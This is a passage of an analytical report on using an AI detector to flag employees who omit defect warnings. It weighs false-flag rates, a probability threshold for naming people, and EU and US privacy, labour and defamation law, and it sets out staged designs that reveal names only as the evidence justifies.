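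Fear of the list can also have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, 100 honest salespeople gave their warnings by phone and produced most of the false flags. If that fear made them confirm each warning by email, false flags would drop from 96 to about 38, and buyers would have the warning in writing. The clearer records Hickman and Brener heard about are this kind of change. But the firm could get the same result by telling everyone to put warnings in writing.

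### The naming threshold

Whether naming someone does more good than harm depends partly on how likely the name is to be correct. A short calculation shows how likely it has to be.

Let p be the probability that the report is right about a person. Let B be the benefit of naming someone correctly, and H the harm of naming someone wrongly. Naming does more good than harm on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

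Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving its p × H to the left gives p × (B + H) > H. The report should therefore name someone only if:

p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the firm doesn't have to measure either one separately. If a wrong name does as much harm as a right one does good, the bar is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the bar is 80%. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Read as a ratio of ten to one, that gives a bar of 91%.

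If H is four times B, distributing the original list of 168 names does far more harm than good. Only 72 of its flags (43%) are correct, for a benefit of 72B, while the 96 false ones do harm equal to 384B. The list would be worth distributing only if H were less than three quarters of B, which means that falsely accusing an employee would have to matter less than catching a guilty one.

B is the benefit of a correct name beyond what the firm could achieve without it, so the better an aggregated report works, the surer the firm must be before it names anyone. If an aggregated report and a new template would bring half the improvement anyway, naming adds only the other half. B is then halved, H is eight times B, and the bar rises from 80% to 89%.

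### A second flag

A firm that can't be sure enough from one flag might require two before naming someone. Suppose it has a second detector with the same sensitivity and specificity, and the two make their mistakes independently. The second detector would confirm 90% of the 72 correct flags, or about 65, and 5% of the 96 false ones, or about 5. The list would shrink to about 70 names, 93% of them correct, but the firm would miss 15 of the 80 people who diverged instead of 8.

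The improvement depends entirely on the two flags being independent. If the same model rereads the same message, it will probably make the same mistake, so two flags will be little more evidence than one. Using a different model helps less than one might hope. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

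Even two models with nothing in common would share errors that come from the records. When the 100 phone users are included, about 60 of the 96 false flags belong to people who gave the warning in a call. Any model that reads only the emails will miss those warnings and flag the same 60 people. If the second model clears nearly all of the other 36, about 62 false flags remain alongside 65 correct ones, so only 51% of the flags are correct, compared with 93% if the models' errors were independent.

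To reach 80%, a second check that confirms 90% of the correct flags can confirm no more than 17% of the false ones. It probably needs different evidence to do that, such as the call recording, the sign-in log or the buyer's account of the sale.

A second reading of the emails also does nothing to show who sent them. The table applies the earlier assumption that the firm traces 85% of correct flags to the right person:

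| What the firm relies on | Flags that are right | Names that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One flag, all staff | 43% | 36% |
| One flag, stricter setting | 71% | 61% |
| One flag, only staff who sold a product with a known defect | 82% | 70% |
| Two independent flags, all staff | 93% | 79% |
| One flag and a customer complaint, if half of such complaints are justified | 95% | 81% |

Three of the rows meet the 80% threshold if the firm considers only whether a divergence occurred. If it also accounts for naming the wrong person, only the complaint does, by one point. Since the 85% is invented and the four-to-one ratio is a guess, no firm should treat 79% and 81% as different. But the table shows that a firm that publishes names needs to check who sent the message as carefully as the message itself.

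The right value of p also depends on what the report claims. "This account sent six quotes without a warning" may be almost certain. "Dana Reyes chose to hide a defect" is much less likely on the same evidence, because the firm must also rule out that someone else used her mailbox or that her director gave the order. Readers will tend to infer the stronger claim even when the report makes only the weaker one.

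### Who sets H and B

The formula doesn't set the ratio, and the people best placed to choose it have a stake in the choice. Management gets most of the benefit when a report names the right person, while someone wrongly named suffers most of the harm, which can outlast the correction. If managers set the ratio alone, they will probably set it too low, as the Post Office in effect did with Horizon. Employees setting it alone might choose a ratio so high that reports would never name anyone, and the customers with leaking pumps would have no say.

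Both sides and someone who speaks for customers should agree on the ratio before the AI runs, because it is too easy to find a reason for a lower bar once a disliked colleague is on the list. They should also write down which errors they counted in p.

The ratio varies from case to case. B is larger if the undisclosed defect could injure someone than if it makes a pump drip. It is also larger for a director whose order affected a whole team than for one salesperson, which is a reason to accept a slightly lower bar for senior people. H depends on who reads the name and what they can do with it. A list that goes to every manager and affects bonuses can do lasting damage. A private question to Dana does much less, so a firm may ask it on far weaker evidence. If the harm of a mistaken question is only a quarter of the benefit of a justified one, the bar is 20%, and even the original list meets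 it.

### Harms that may not be traded

Some people would reject the calculation whatever the ratio. It lets enough correct names outweigh the harm to an innocent employee, who gets none of the benefit. Robert Nozick argued more generally in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that suffers a loss now for its own later good, only separate people with their own lives. On this view, rights limit what anyone may do to improve the total. Even with two truly independent flags, the firm would falsely accuse about five people every quarter, and that would be acceptable under the formula.

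Every system of discipline sometimes punishes the innocent, and if no risk of that were acceptable, nobody could ever dismiss a thief. Most people who hold the view therefore accept some risk but insist on certain conditions, however good the results are on average. For instance, a person must have a real chance to answer the evidence, and the firm must not keep using a method it knows to be unreliable when a better one is available.

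The evidence must also be about the individual's own conduct. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any given spectator is more likely than not to have got in without paying, with a probability of 50.1%. Yet it seems plainly unjust to make one of them pay damages on that basis alone. A detector can produce the same injustice at much higher probabilities. Suppose 19 of the 20 people on a sales team left out warnings. Any given member then has a 95% chance of being among them, which meets the threshold, so the firm could name a new recruit on the team without reading any of the recruit's messages.

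A firm should therefore treat the threshold as a minimum. It should not name anyone unless it reaches the threshold, and even then it needs evidence about what that particular person did and has to hear their side. Process owners are different because they accepted responsibility for the process when they took the job, so the firm can ask them to explain a bad result without first estimating how likely they are to be guilty of anything.

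## What the law says about group and named reports

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives accused employees some chance to answer the evidence. They can see what the firm holds about them, correct errors and contest a decision that a machine made alone. The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A report that names Dana Reyes is clearly personal data, but a count for her team may not be, depending on what a reader could work out from it.

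### When a group report is personal data

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. It usually does cover pseudonymized data, at least for whoever can reverse the codes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out three tests for anonymity in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that the first test was previously called "No Singling Out".

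| Test | What the data must not allow | How a report at the invented firm could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | Finding a combination of details that fits only one person | An export has one row per employee, and only one row fits an account manager in Team 14. |
| No linkage | Matching a record to other data about the same person | A manager recognizes Dana's row from the weeks she was away. |
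| No inference | Working out a fact about one person that depends on that person's data | A group's count falls from three flags to two when Dana leaves it. |

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails one, the firm has to examine whether a reader could really identify someone. The risk must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

Two of the EDPB's examples illustrate weaknesses of minimum group sizes. In one, a reader subtracts the pay of five engineers from the total for all six and learns that the sixth earns €70,000. In the other, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5. The EDPB treats this as information about each member. The same reasoning would apply to a team of five with five flags.

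The firm must also consider who might try to identify people, including colleagues and rogue employees, and the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would have a motive. A contract that forbids re-identification can only supplement technical protection, so a company policy against matching codes to people wouldn't be enough alone. The EDPB also tells firms not to call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, which calls into question Microsoft's use of that label on exports with one row per employee.

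A group report can be personal data about the group's manager even if it identifies none of the members. Information relates to a person if someone uses it to evaluate them. The EDPB's example is a car's service record that a garage uses to judge its mechanic. By the same reasoning, Team 14's count becomes data about the team's manager once the firm uses it to judge that manager.

A fully anonymous report is exempt from the GDPR, but the GDPR still applies when the AI reads identifiable people's messages to produce it. The firm needs a legal basis for that reading and has to tell staff about it.

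The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB could change them. It took comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

### Coded comments sent to a consultant

The EDPB drew heavily on *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, a September 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that handles failing banks. After it dealt with the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could trace the codes to people.

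The SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, and some complained. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that decision, but the CJEU overturned the lower court's ruling.

The judges held that a personal opinion always relates to the person who expressed it. But they rejected the EDPS's view that coded data is personal data for everybody as long as someone holds the key. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, including by cross-checking other information, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. The SRB still had to inform the commenters, because that duty applies when an organization collects people's data, and the SRB knew who they were at that point.

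The case went back to the lower court, but the parties withdrew it in December 2025. The EDPS still regards the judgment as "fully valid and binding", according to IAPP's *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*. The judgment concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which courts interpret the same way as the GDPR.

A report on "Employee K-207" remains personal data for the invented firm because the firm holds the key. This is true even if the report goes to a manager who lacks the key, since the manager works for the firm. An independent researcher who receives the same report might hold anonymous data, but a vendor that runs the AI on the firm's instructions would not, because the EDPB judges such a vendor from its client's perspective. Either way, the firm must tell staff beforehand who will receive their data, even in coded form.

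### Whether the definition has changed

The legal definition of personal data has not changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment under which information would not be personal data for an organization that can't identify the person, even if another organization can. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the amendment, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

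On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymized data is personal, reflecting the SRB judgment. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb thinks the text would still narrow the definition, putting many pseudonymous identifiers outside the GDPR. noyb also objects that companies would generally be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data with AI. That presumption could make a values detector easier for an employer to justify.

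None of this is law yet. In late November, the European Parliament had still not adopted the position needed for negotiations to proceed, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### What Amazon could keep about each worker

The GDPR also requires employers to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. The French regulator, the CNIL, applied this rule to Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's French warehouses. Workers there record each task with a handheld scanner, and Amazon used the scans to measure their speed and idle time.

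In December 2023, the CNIL fined Amazon €32 million. It objected to indicators that tracked how long a scanner had been inactive and how fast a worker scanned items. Amazon also kept all the data and the resulting statistics for every worker for 31 days, which the CNIL considered excessive, as Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports. The CNIL thought supervisors could plan and assess work using live data and a selection of totals, such as weekly ones.

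Those weekly totals still described individual workers, so the decision doesn't establish that employers may report only on groups. It does suggest that a firm should ask what each reader needs. For example, someone investigating Dana's six orders needs her name, but someone rewriting the quoting template doesn't.

In December 2025, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million on appeal. It found some of the real-time productivity tracking lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. Employers in France can therefore measure individuals in some circumstances, but the remaining fine is still a good reason to limit what they collect.

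### When German law treats a group as its members

German law can protect employees even when a report identifies none of them. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the staff's elected body, before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" broadly, so the rule covers any technology capable of such monitoring.

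In rulings from 1986 and 1994, the court extended this to data about groups. Group data counts as monitoring of individuals if the pressure on the group reaches its individual members. This is likely in a small group whose members share responsibility for a result, because everyone can see who is holding the others back. A team of ten with a joint sales target could well qualify, while a department of 200 probably would not. The court has set no fixed number, and a group of five that meets the minimum group size in a vendor's software may still be small enough for the rule to apply.

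The works council can negotiate with the employer over what the AI reads, how large a group must be to be reported on, and who sees the results. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can also go to court to stop an employer that starts using the AI without its agreement, and the law entitles it to an outside expert when it has to assess AI. Employees at a firm without a works council have none of these powers.

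A values detector would probably need the works council's agreement even if it published only company-wide totals, because it reads messages from identifiable senders. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* (2024) shows that a works council can have a say in monitoring even when nothing is recorded or stored. It concerned headsets that let supervisors listen to staff talking to one another.

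Agreement doesn't make every system lawful. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), an employer compared each caseworker's workload figures with the group's average. The system displayed a person's data only if it deviated substantially, and only to that person and their direct superior. The court still found a serious and unjustified intrusion, because the system would have recorded most of what people did throughout their working hours. A detector that names only people above a threshold also has to examine everyone first. Checking sales messages for one rule is less intrusive, but checking for a long list of values could be much closer to the caseworkers' system.

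### What Dana can demand

Once a report names Dana, the GDPR requires the firm to tell her why it processes her data, who receives the data and how long the firm will keep it. She can also ask for a copy, which the firm must normally provide within a month and which should include flags nobody has acted on.

Dana can also have inaccurate data corrected. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered how this right applies to an exam script and the examiner's comments. Candidates can't use it to improve their answers afterwards, but the data would be inaccurate if, for example, the scripts were mixed up and a candidate was credited with someone else's answers. Misattributing a quote is a very similar error, so if a colleague sent the six quotes from Dana's mailbox, she can demand a correction. A finding that she "chose to hide a defect" is harder to correct because the firm may call it a judgment,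 but she can still challenge the facts behind it.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissing Dana because of a flag would count, but asking her about the flag probably would not. When an exception allows an automated decision, she generally has the right to contest it and to have a person review it. An employer can't avoid the rule by having a manager sign whatever the AI produces. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

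The Commission wanted to reword this rule too, but the Council's first draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Under a stricter rule that EU countries had to adopt by 2 December 2026, only a human may decide to suspend platform workers, such as delivery riders, or end their contracts.

#### More protection from a colleague's accusation

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects the accused as well as the people who report them. Anyone accused in a report is presumed innocent and has the right to be heard and to see their file. Authorities must protect their identity during an investigation, and a company's internal reporting channel must keep the names of people mentioned in a report confidential. EU countries must also penalize anyone who knowingly reports something false.

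However, the directive defines a reporting person as a human being, so a flag from an AI isn't a whistleblower's report. If a colleague accused Dana of hiding a safety defect, she could have these protections, but if the AI accused her, she would have to rely on the GDPR and her country's employment law. The directive also covers only breaches of certain EU laws, including those on product safety and consumer protection. Many departures from a code of conduct break no law, so the directive wouldn't cover them even if a person reported them. A firm could use its own policy to give people the same protections when an AI accuses them.

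### The AI Act's duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. A detector that assesses whether each salesperson kept the commitment on defects fits that description well.

The duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Legance's *What’s at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates the provisional deal between the Council and Parliament to 7 May, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the change's adoption to 29 June. Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date covers employment.

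An employer will then have to tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Anyone the system's output significantly affects will be able to ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the decision. The system's provider will have to state how accurate it is. A firm that builds its own detector will also be its provider, so it will need to measure the error rates itself. But the Act doesn't require it to publish the share of flags that are correct, so a firm could state 95% specificity without disclosing that most of the people on its list were wrongly flagged.

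It is less clear whether these duties cover a detector that produces only totals. If the system judges each person before it adds up the results, it still evaluates individuals' behavior, and hiding the names probably won't exempt it. A system that links its findings only to templates or products has a better case for being outside the category.

### Accusations in American law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, though California's privacy law lets employees of larger businesses see and correct information about themselves. In most states, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that isn't specifically illegal, so a mistaken AI report doesn't by itself make a dismissal unlawful.

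Someone wrongly named may be able to sue for defamation. This generally requires a false statement of fact about the person, communicated to someone else by a speaker who was at least negligent. Falsely reporting that "Dana Reyes hid a defect from six customers" could qualify. Asking only Dana about it would not, because nobody else hears the accusation.

The defense of qualified privilege protects accusations that an employer shares in good faith with people who have a legitimate reason to know, such as an investigator or a direct manager. An employer can lose this defense by spreading the accusation too widely, or by making it while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. A firm that has calculated that only 43% of its flags are correct, but still circulates all 168 names as fact, would struggle to show good faith. Choosing not to measure its errors may not protect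 the firm either, because courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as recklessness.

#### False statements by chatbots

Lawsuits over false statements by AI have so far mostly targeted the companies that make it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who got the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. An employer would have more trouble with the same defense, because it gives managers the list of names expecting them to rely on it.

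Meta and Google have faced similar claims. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 after its AI falsely tied him to the 2021 Capitol riot, and Starbuck sued Google that October. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. None of these cases concerns an employer's internal report, where qualified privilege would matter much more.

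#### How small a group can sue

An unnamed member of a group can also sue for defamation if the group is small enough for the statement to point to each member. In 1952, after a book made sexual allegations about staff at the Neiman Marcus department store, a federal court in New York let members of a group of 25 salesmen continue their case but dismissed the claims of saleswomen, who belonged to a group of 382.

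American courts set no fixed limit on group size in defamation claims, but most successful claims have involved groups of 25 or fewer. A false statement that most of Team 14's ten members hid defects could therefore defame each of them. A false statement that three of the ten did so is less likely to defame each member, because it implies that most of the team did not. A minimum group size of five or ten may meet a software vendor's standard and still leave the firm open to a claim.

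#### State and city rules in 2026

Several states and cities regulate automated employment decisions, mainly to prevent discrimination:

| Place | Since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Employers must tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and must not use it in a way that discriminates. |
| California, civil rights rules | 1 October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated employment decisions, and employers must keep the related records for four years. |
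| California, privacy rules | In force since 1 January 2026, with compliance on automated decisions due by 1 January 2027 | Larger businesses must give notice and explain the system when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions such as dismissal. |
| New York City | July 2023 | Automated tools for hiring or promotion need a yearly bias audit, and candidates must get notice. |

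Illinois law comes closest to covering a values report because it applies to discipline. If the firm uses flags to decide whom to discipline, it has to tell its Illinois employees. But none of these laws requires a flag to be correct. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of every racial and age group would satisfy a rule against discrimination and still put 96 blameless people on the list.

### Where the law is silent on aggregated reports

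Neither European nor American law sets a minimum group size for workplace reports, specifies how accurate a team's count must be, or requires a firm to correct its totals for the detector's errors. If a bad correction shows a department's rate as 15.3% when the true rate is 4%, the department's members have no data protection right to have the figure corrected, because it isn't personal data about any of them. The department's head may have that right if the firm uses the figure to evaluate the head's work.

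The GDPR's preamble says that processing for statistical purposes produces aggregate data, and that nobody should use the result to support decisions about a particular person. If a firm tells staff it wants only statistics, then uses Team 14's count to start looking for the person responsible, the search is no longer a statistical use, and the firm would need a separate justification for it.

California's privacy law excludes aggregate information if nobody can reasonably link it to a person. But if the six pump buyers sued the firm, their lawyers could still ask for the quarterly reports to show that management knew about the missing warnings. They could also ask for the sales messages behind the totals, which would identify Dana anyway.

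## Designs between full aggregation and naming

No design can guarantee Dana's anonymity, but the firm can control who learns Dana's name, when, and on what evidence. Software companies, airlines, hospitals and a campaign against sexual assault have each built ways to do this.

### A code in place of the name

Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, shows many of its reviewers a code instead of an employee's name. In Microsoft's example, an employee called John Smith appears as ANON2340, without a job title, department or location. Codes are the default for staff who handle alerts about insider risks, such as data theft, and for analysts who review alerts about messages.

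Microsoft also separates roles, so the people who write the policies can't open the alerts, and investigators can't rewrite the policies. The software checks employees only after an administrator has added them to a policy and switched on specific indicators. An audit log records what administrators do, including when they look at a user's activity. Microsoft argues that codes help prevent bias. This is plausible, but its privacy guide cites no test of it.

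The main weakness of hiding a sender's name is that the messages can still reveal it. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, a reviewer can read the whole message and, for a Teams chat, up to 20 messages on either side of it. A reply that begins "Thanks, Dana" identifies her even if the software hides her name. The reviewer can also download the conversation with a file that includes usernames.

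A code can also identify the wrong person, because if an employee covered by a policy is invited to a scheduled meeting, the software checks the whole transcript, including what other people said.

Several people can find the name behind a code. Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management* describes a setting for insider-risk alerts that shows the names of everyone with a current or past match. Exports to Microsoft's legal search tool also show names, although spreadsheet exports keep the codes. Someone reviewing messages can open a legal case in which the software fills in the employee's identity, or use a template that alerts the employee's manager.

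The invented firm could do better by giving reviewers only the facts they need, such as the product, the date its defect went on the register, the date of the order and whether the AI found a warning. One person outside the sales department would hold the key to the names and reveal one at a time, with a written reason and a second person's approval. However, reviewers wouldn't see the messages themselves, so they couldn't tell when the AI had misread one.

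### A colleague who holds the key

US airlines run voluntary programs that use a gatekeeper so the airlines can learn from flight recordings without turning them into evidence against pilots. A notice summarized in PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026) counts 57 existing programs and 12 new ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), describes how they work.

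After a flight, software compares the flight data with set limits, such as a bank angle of 45 degrees, and hides anything that could identify the crew. Analysts rule out faulty sensors, then look for trends by airport, aircraft type or phase of flight. Only the gatekeeper, usually a member of the pilots' union, can link an event to a crew. If the analysts need to know more about a serious event, such as a bank of 60 degrees, the gatekeeper must agree before anyone contacts the pilot, and normally makes the contact.

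In the FAA's sample plan, analysts have seven business days to check the data before the airline permanently removes the identifying details. The plan also bars the airline from disciplining pilots over anything the program finds. The FAA promises not to use data from approved programs for enforcement, except against deliberate or criminal acts.

The evidence that this makes flying safer is mostly expert judgment. After a demonstration study, the FAA (1998) concluded that using such data "clearly enhances safety". In its 2004 guidance, the FAA added that airlines with these programs agree the programs have prevented serious accidents, but conceded that it is almost impossible to put a dollar value on accidents that never happened. Neither statement compares accident rates with and without a gatekeeper.

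A gatekeeper at the firm could ask Dana whether she had phoned the buyers, then tell the analysts only that "the seller gave the warning by phone". The analysts could correct the count without learning who the seller was. But the firm would have to adapt the airlines' rules. Deleting identities after seven days would keep anyone from noticing that the same person leaves out warnings every quarter. A complete ban on discipline would protect a salesperson who lied to six buyers, so the firm would need an exception for deliberate concealment, and someone would have to decide when it applied.

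### Accusations that stay sealed until they match

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to help people who are afraid to be the first to accuse someone. A victim of harassment gives an allegation to a trusted agent, who keeps it sealed until a set number of other people accuse the same person. The agent then sends the allegations to the authorities together.

Nobody who makes a deposit knows whether anyone else has done so. This reduces the fear of standing alone and means later accusers aren't copying the first one, unless they have colluded. The agent has little discretion because the rule for opening the allegations is fixed in advance.

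Callisto, a nonprofit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault at US colleges. Its head explained in Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence* that survivors enter identifying details of the offender, such as a phone number or social media account, which stay encrypted until there is a match. When two survivors name the same person, a confidential advocate contacts the survivors and explains their options, according to Callisto. The names therefore don't go straight to an employer or college.

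In its report on the 2017–18 school year, Callisto stated that 10% of the records in its matching system had matched since 2015, and 15% that year. Some of these matches might have gone undetected without the system, but about nine in ten records were still sealed. Callisto also found that survivors who visited its website were six times as likely to report the assault to their college or the police. The website may not have caused the difference, because people who look for such a site may already be more willing to report.

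An escrow also depends on its agent staying in business. Callisto later announced that it would probably have to close because of funding problems.

An escrow helps people who are afraid to be the first to report someone. Software doesn't need that help, so the firm would use an escrow only to require more evidence. A second flag from the same detector would add little. Suppose the firm opens a person's file after a second flag within a year, and the same 80 people diverge every quarter. The firm would open nearly all of their files, but also those of about 82 of the 100 honest salespeople who give their warnings by phone, and about 4 other blameless people. Only 48% of the opened files would belong to people who diverged. Requiring a customer complaint as well as a flag would provide much stronger evidence, but a buyer may not complain until the seal they bought leaks.

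A report about someone who hides a dangerous defect from a single buyer may never find a match, so that person's name could stay sealed forever. Ayres and Unkovic would let victims make a direct complaint at any time, but a detector can't decide to make one, so the firm has to write an exception for serious cases into its rules. The firm can at least warn the buyer immediately, since that requires the order number and not the seller's name.

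### Feedback that goes to the person first

Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a program for doctors who draw unusually many patient complaints. Staff code the complaints and calculate a risk score for each doctor, giving recent complaints more weight. A trained colleague visits the doctors with the highest scores, generally the top 3–8% of a medical group, and shows them how they compare with their peers and what patients wrote.

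The visit is confidential and carries no punishment. If the pattern continues after two or three rounds of visits, a superior draws up a plan with the doctor, and discipline is a rare last step. Allegations such as harassment or working while impaired skip the visits and go directly to the appropriate authority. The colleague and a small committee also know the doctor's name, so the feedback isn't completely private. Before the visit, they use the name to check the data and must agree that the doctor stands out.

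Pichert, Hoffman and colleagues followed 124 doctors who received these visits at Sanford Health, a hospital group based in South Dakota. Of these, 60% improved, 33% did not and 7% left. The study had no comparison group, and the program chose doctors because their scores were high, so some scores would probably have fallen anyway. The researchers also report a return of more than $4 for every $1 spent, but that figure depends on their assumption that the program caused a quarter of the savings on malpractice claims.

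A sister program collects reports from co-workers. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2016) found that 71% of the people who received feedback were not named again within a year. But such reports are rare. In *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers*, only 9.1% of 35,120 doctors had even one. Many people named once might therefore not have been named again the next year even without feedback.

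Ethos, an Australian adaptation of Vanderbilt's program, gives some evidence about a whole workplace. Westbrook, Urwin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours*, surveyed staff at five hospitals before the program and about three years into it. The share reporting frequent incivility or bullying fell from 41.7% to 35.5%. Medical staff, the original program's main target, showed no significant change. The study had no comparison hospitals, the response rate fell from 31% to 17%, and the pandemic came between the two surveys.

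Asking Dana privately has advantages for the firm that don't depend on these results. She can correct the AI before a manager reads anything, and she can still warn her buyers. But someone who hid a defect on purpose could learn from the question how to avoid the detector.

Private feedback can also hide a shared cause. If 24 salespeople each get a confidential note about the same template, each may think the problem is theirs alone, as the subpostmasters did with Horizon. Pichert and colleagues acknowledge that several high-risk doctors in one department may point to a problem with the system or team. Whoever sends the notes should therefore count them by template, product and team.

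### A report that its owner must answer

The firm can also send a report on a process to the process's owner, and the FAA's guidance shows how to make sure the owner responds. Trend reports go regularly to the departments that can act on them, such as training or maintenance. A log records each problem, the analysis, the action taken, who was told and the outcome. Senior managers receive a summary.

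An airline that ignores a dangerous trend can also lose its protection from enforcement, because the rule that the FAA (2001) adopted makes that protection depend on the agency's continuing approval, which the agency can withdraw. The firm could similarly give the owner of its quoting process 30 days to reply to a report and send unanswered reports to the board.

The owner may fix only the paperwork. A new "defects discussed" box on the template could pass the detector even if no buyer learns about the seal, so someone should call a few buyers after the change. The owner may also lack the power to fix the real cause, such as an order from the sales director. A process report also won't stop someone who hides defects whatever the template looks like. If omissions continue after the template changes and come from only a few people, the firm has a reason to look at individuals.

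### The firm's five stages

The firm can combine these designs so that it discloses each name only as widely as the evidence justifies. The table covers one quarter. The hours are rough estimates, and the numbers after the first stage are invented, except for the error rates carried over from earlier.

| Stage | Who learns what | Staff time | People still in question | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
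| 1. Corrected rates by department | Analysts see totals. | 8 hours | 88 | 80 false flags on people who sold nothing with a known defect |
| 2. A look at the process | The process owner sees templates and products. | 20 hours | 64 | Blame for 24 people whose template had no space for defects |
| 3. Human review | Reviewers from outside sales see the evidence. | 17 hours | 54 | 10 false positives, while 5 more flags move to the right person |
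| 4. A reply from the person | The gatekeeper talks to each person. | 54 hours | 9 | 6 wrong names, 9 people who followed orders and 30 who put a slip right |
| 5. Investigation, then a name | An investigator sees nine names, and a manager sees only those with proof. | 36 hours | 7 or fewer | The last wrong names, if the buyers' accounts settle them |

Stage 1 checks only the 400 people who sold a product with a known defect, which leaves 88 flags, 72 of them correct. Dana's department has 40 of these sellers and 29 flags. After correction for the detector's errors, its rate is about 79%, compared with 13% for everyone else. The standard error for the department is about 8 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The eight hours don't include the hand-checking needed to measure the detector's error rates.

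**Stage 2.** Of the department's 29 flags, 24 come from the renewal template, which has no space for defects. The gatekeeper speaks to six of the people who used it, including Dana, and asks how quoting works rather than asking them to defend themselves. Dana mentions the director's order, and others confirm it. The gatekeeper reports the order without saying who described it.

**Stage 3.** The other 64 flags include 16 false positives and about 7 misattributions, so only 41 of the names (64%) are right. Reviewers spend half an hour on each of 20 flags and find that call recordings and sign-in logs settle most of the mistakes. They then make just those two checks on the other 44, at ten minutes each. Of the 54 people left, 46 (85%) did leave out a warning. That would pass a naming threshold of 80%, but nobody has yet heard from them.

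**Stage 4.** The gatekeeper privately presents the evidence to each person. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports that first visits in Vanderbilt's program averaged just over half an hour, so 54 conversations would take the gatekeeper about 27 hours and the employees the same total. Six people prove the flag wrong, nine were following a superior's order, and 30 admit a slip and contact the buyer. The gatekeeper has no reason to pass on the names of those 30.

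Nine people still dispute the flag or don't reply, and seven of them (78%) did leave out a warning. That share is lower than before the conversations because the people who admitted a slip were all correctly flagged and have left the group. The remaining group therefore has a higher share of innocent people than the group that admitted a slip, although a manager might assume that anyone who still denies the flag is probably lying.

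In stage 5, an investigator from outside the sales department spends about four hours on each of the nine, including a call to the buyer. A manager is named only if there is evidence of what that person did. The seven may still include people who forgot, so the finding should state what the evidence shows about intent.

The whole procedure takes about 135 hours a quarter, or a little over three weeks of one person's work. It never finds the eight people the detector missed. If the firm can't spare that much time, it should stop after stage 2, which takes 28 hours and finds both the template and the director's order.

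### Delay, discretion and names on file

The five stages could easily run into the next quarter. A dishonest salesperson can deceive more buyers in that time, and even honest salespeople can forget which customers they phoned. Warning the affected buyers during stage 1 prevents much of the harm. The firm should also set a deadline for each stage and let cases of deliberate concealment go straight to the investigator.

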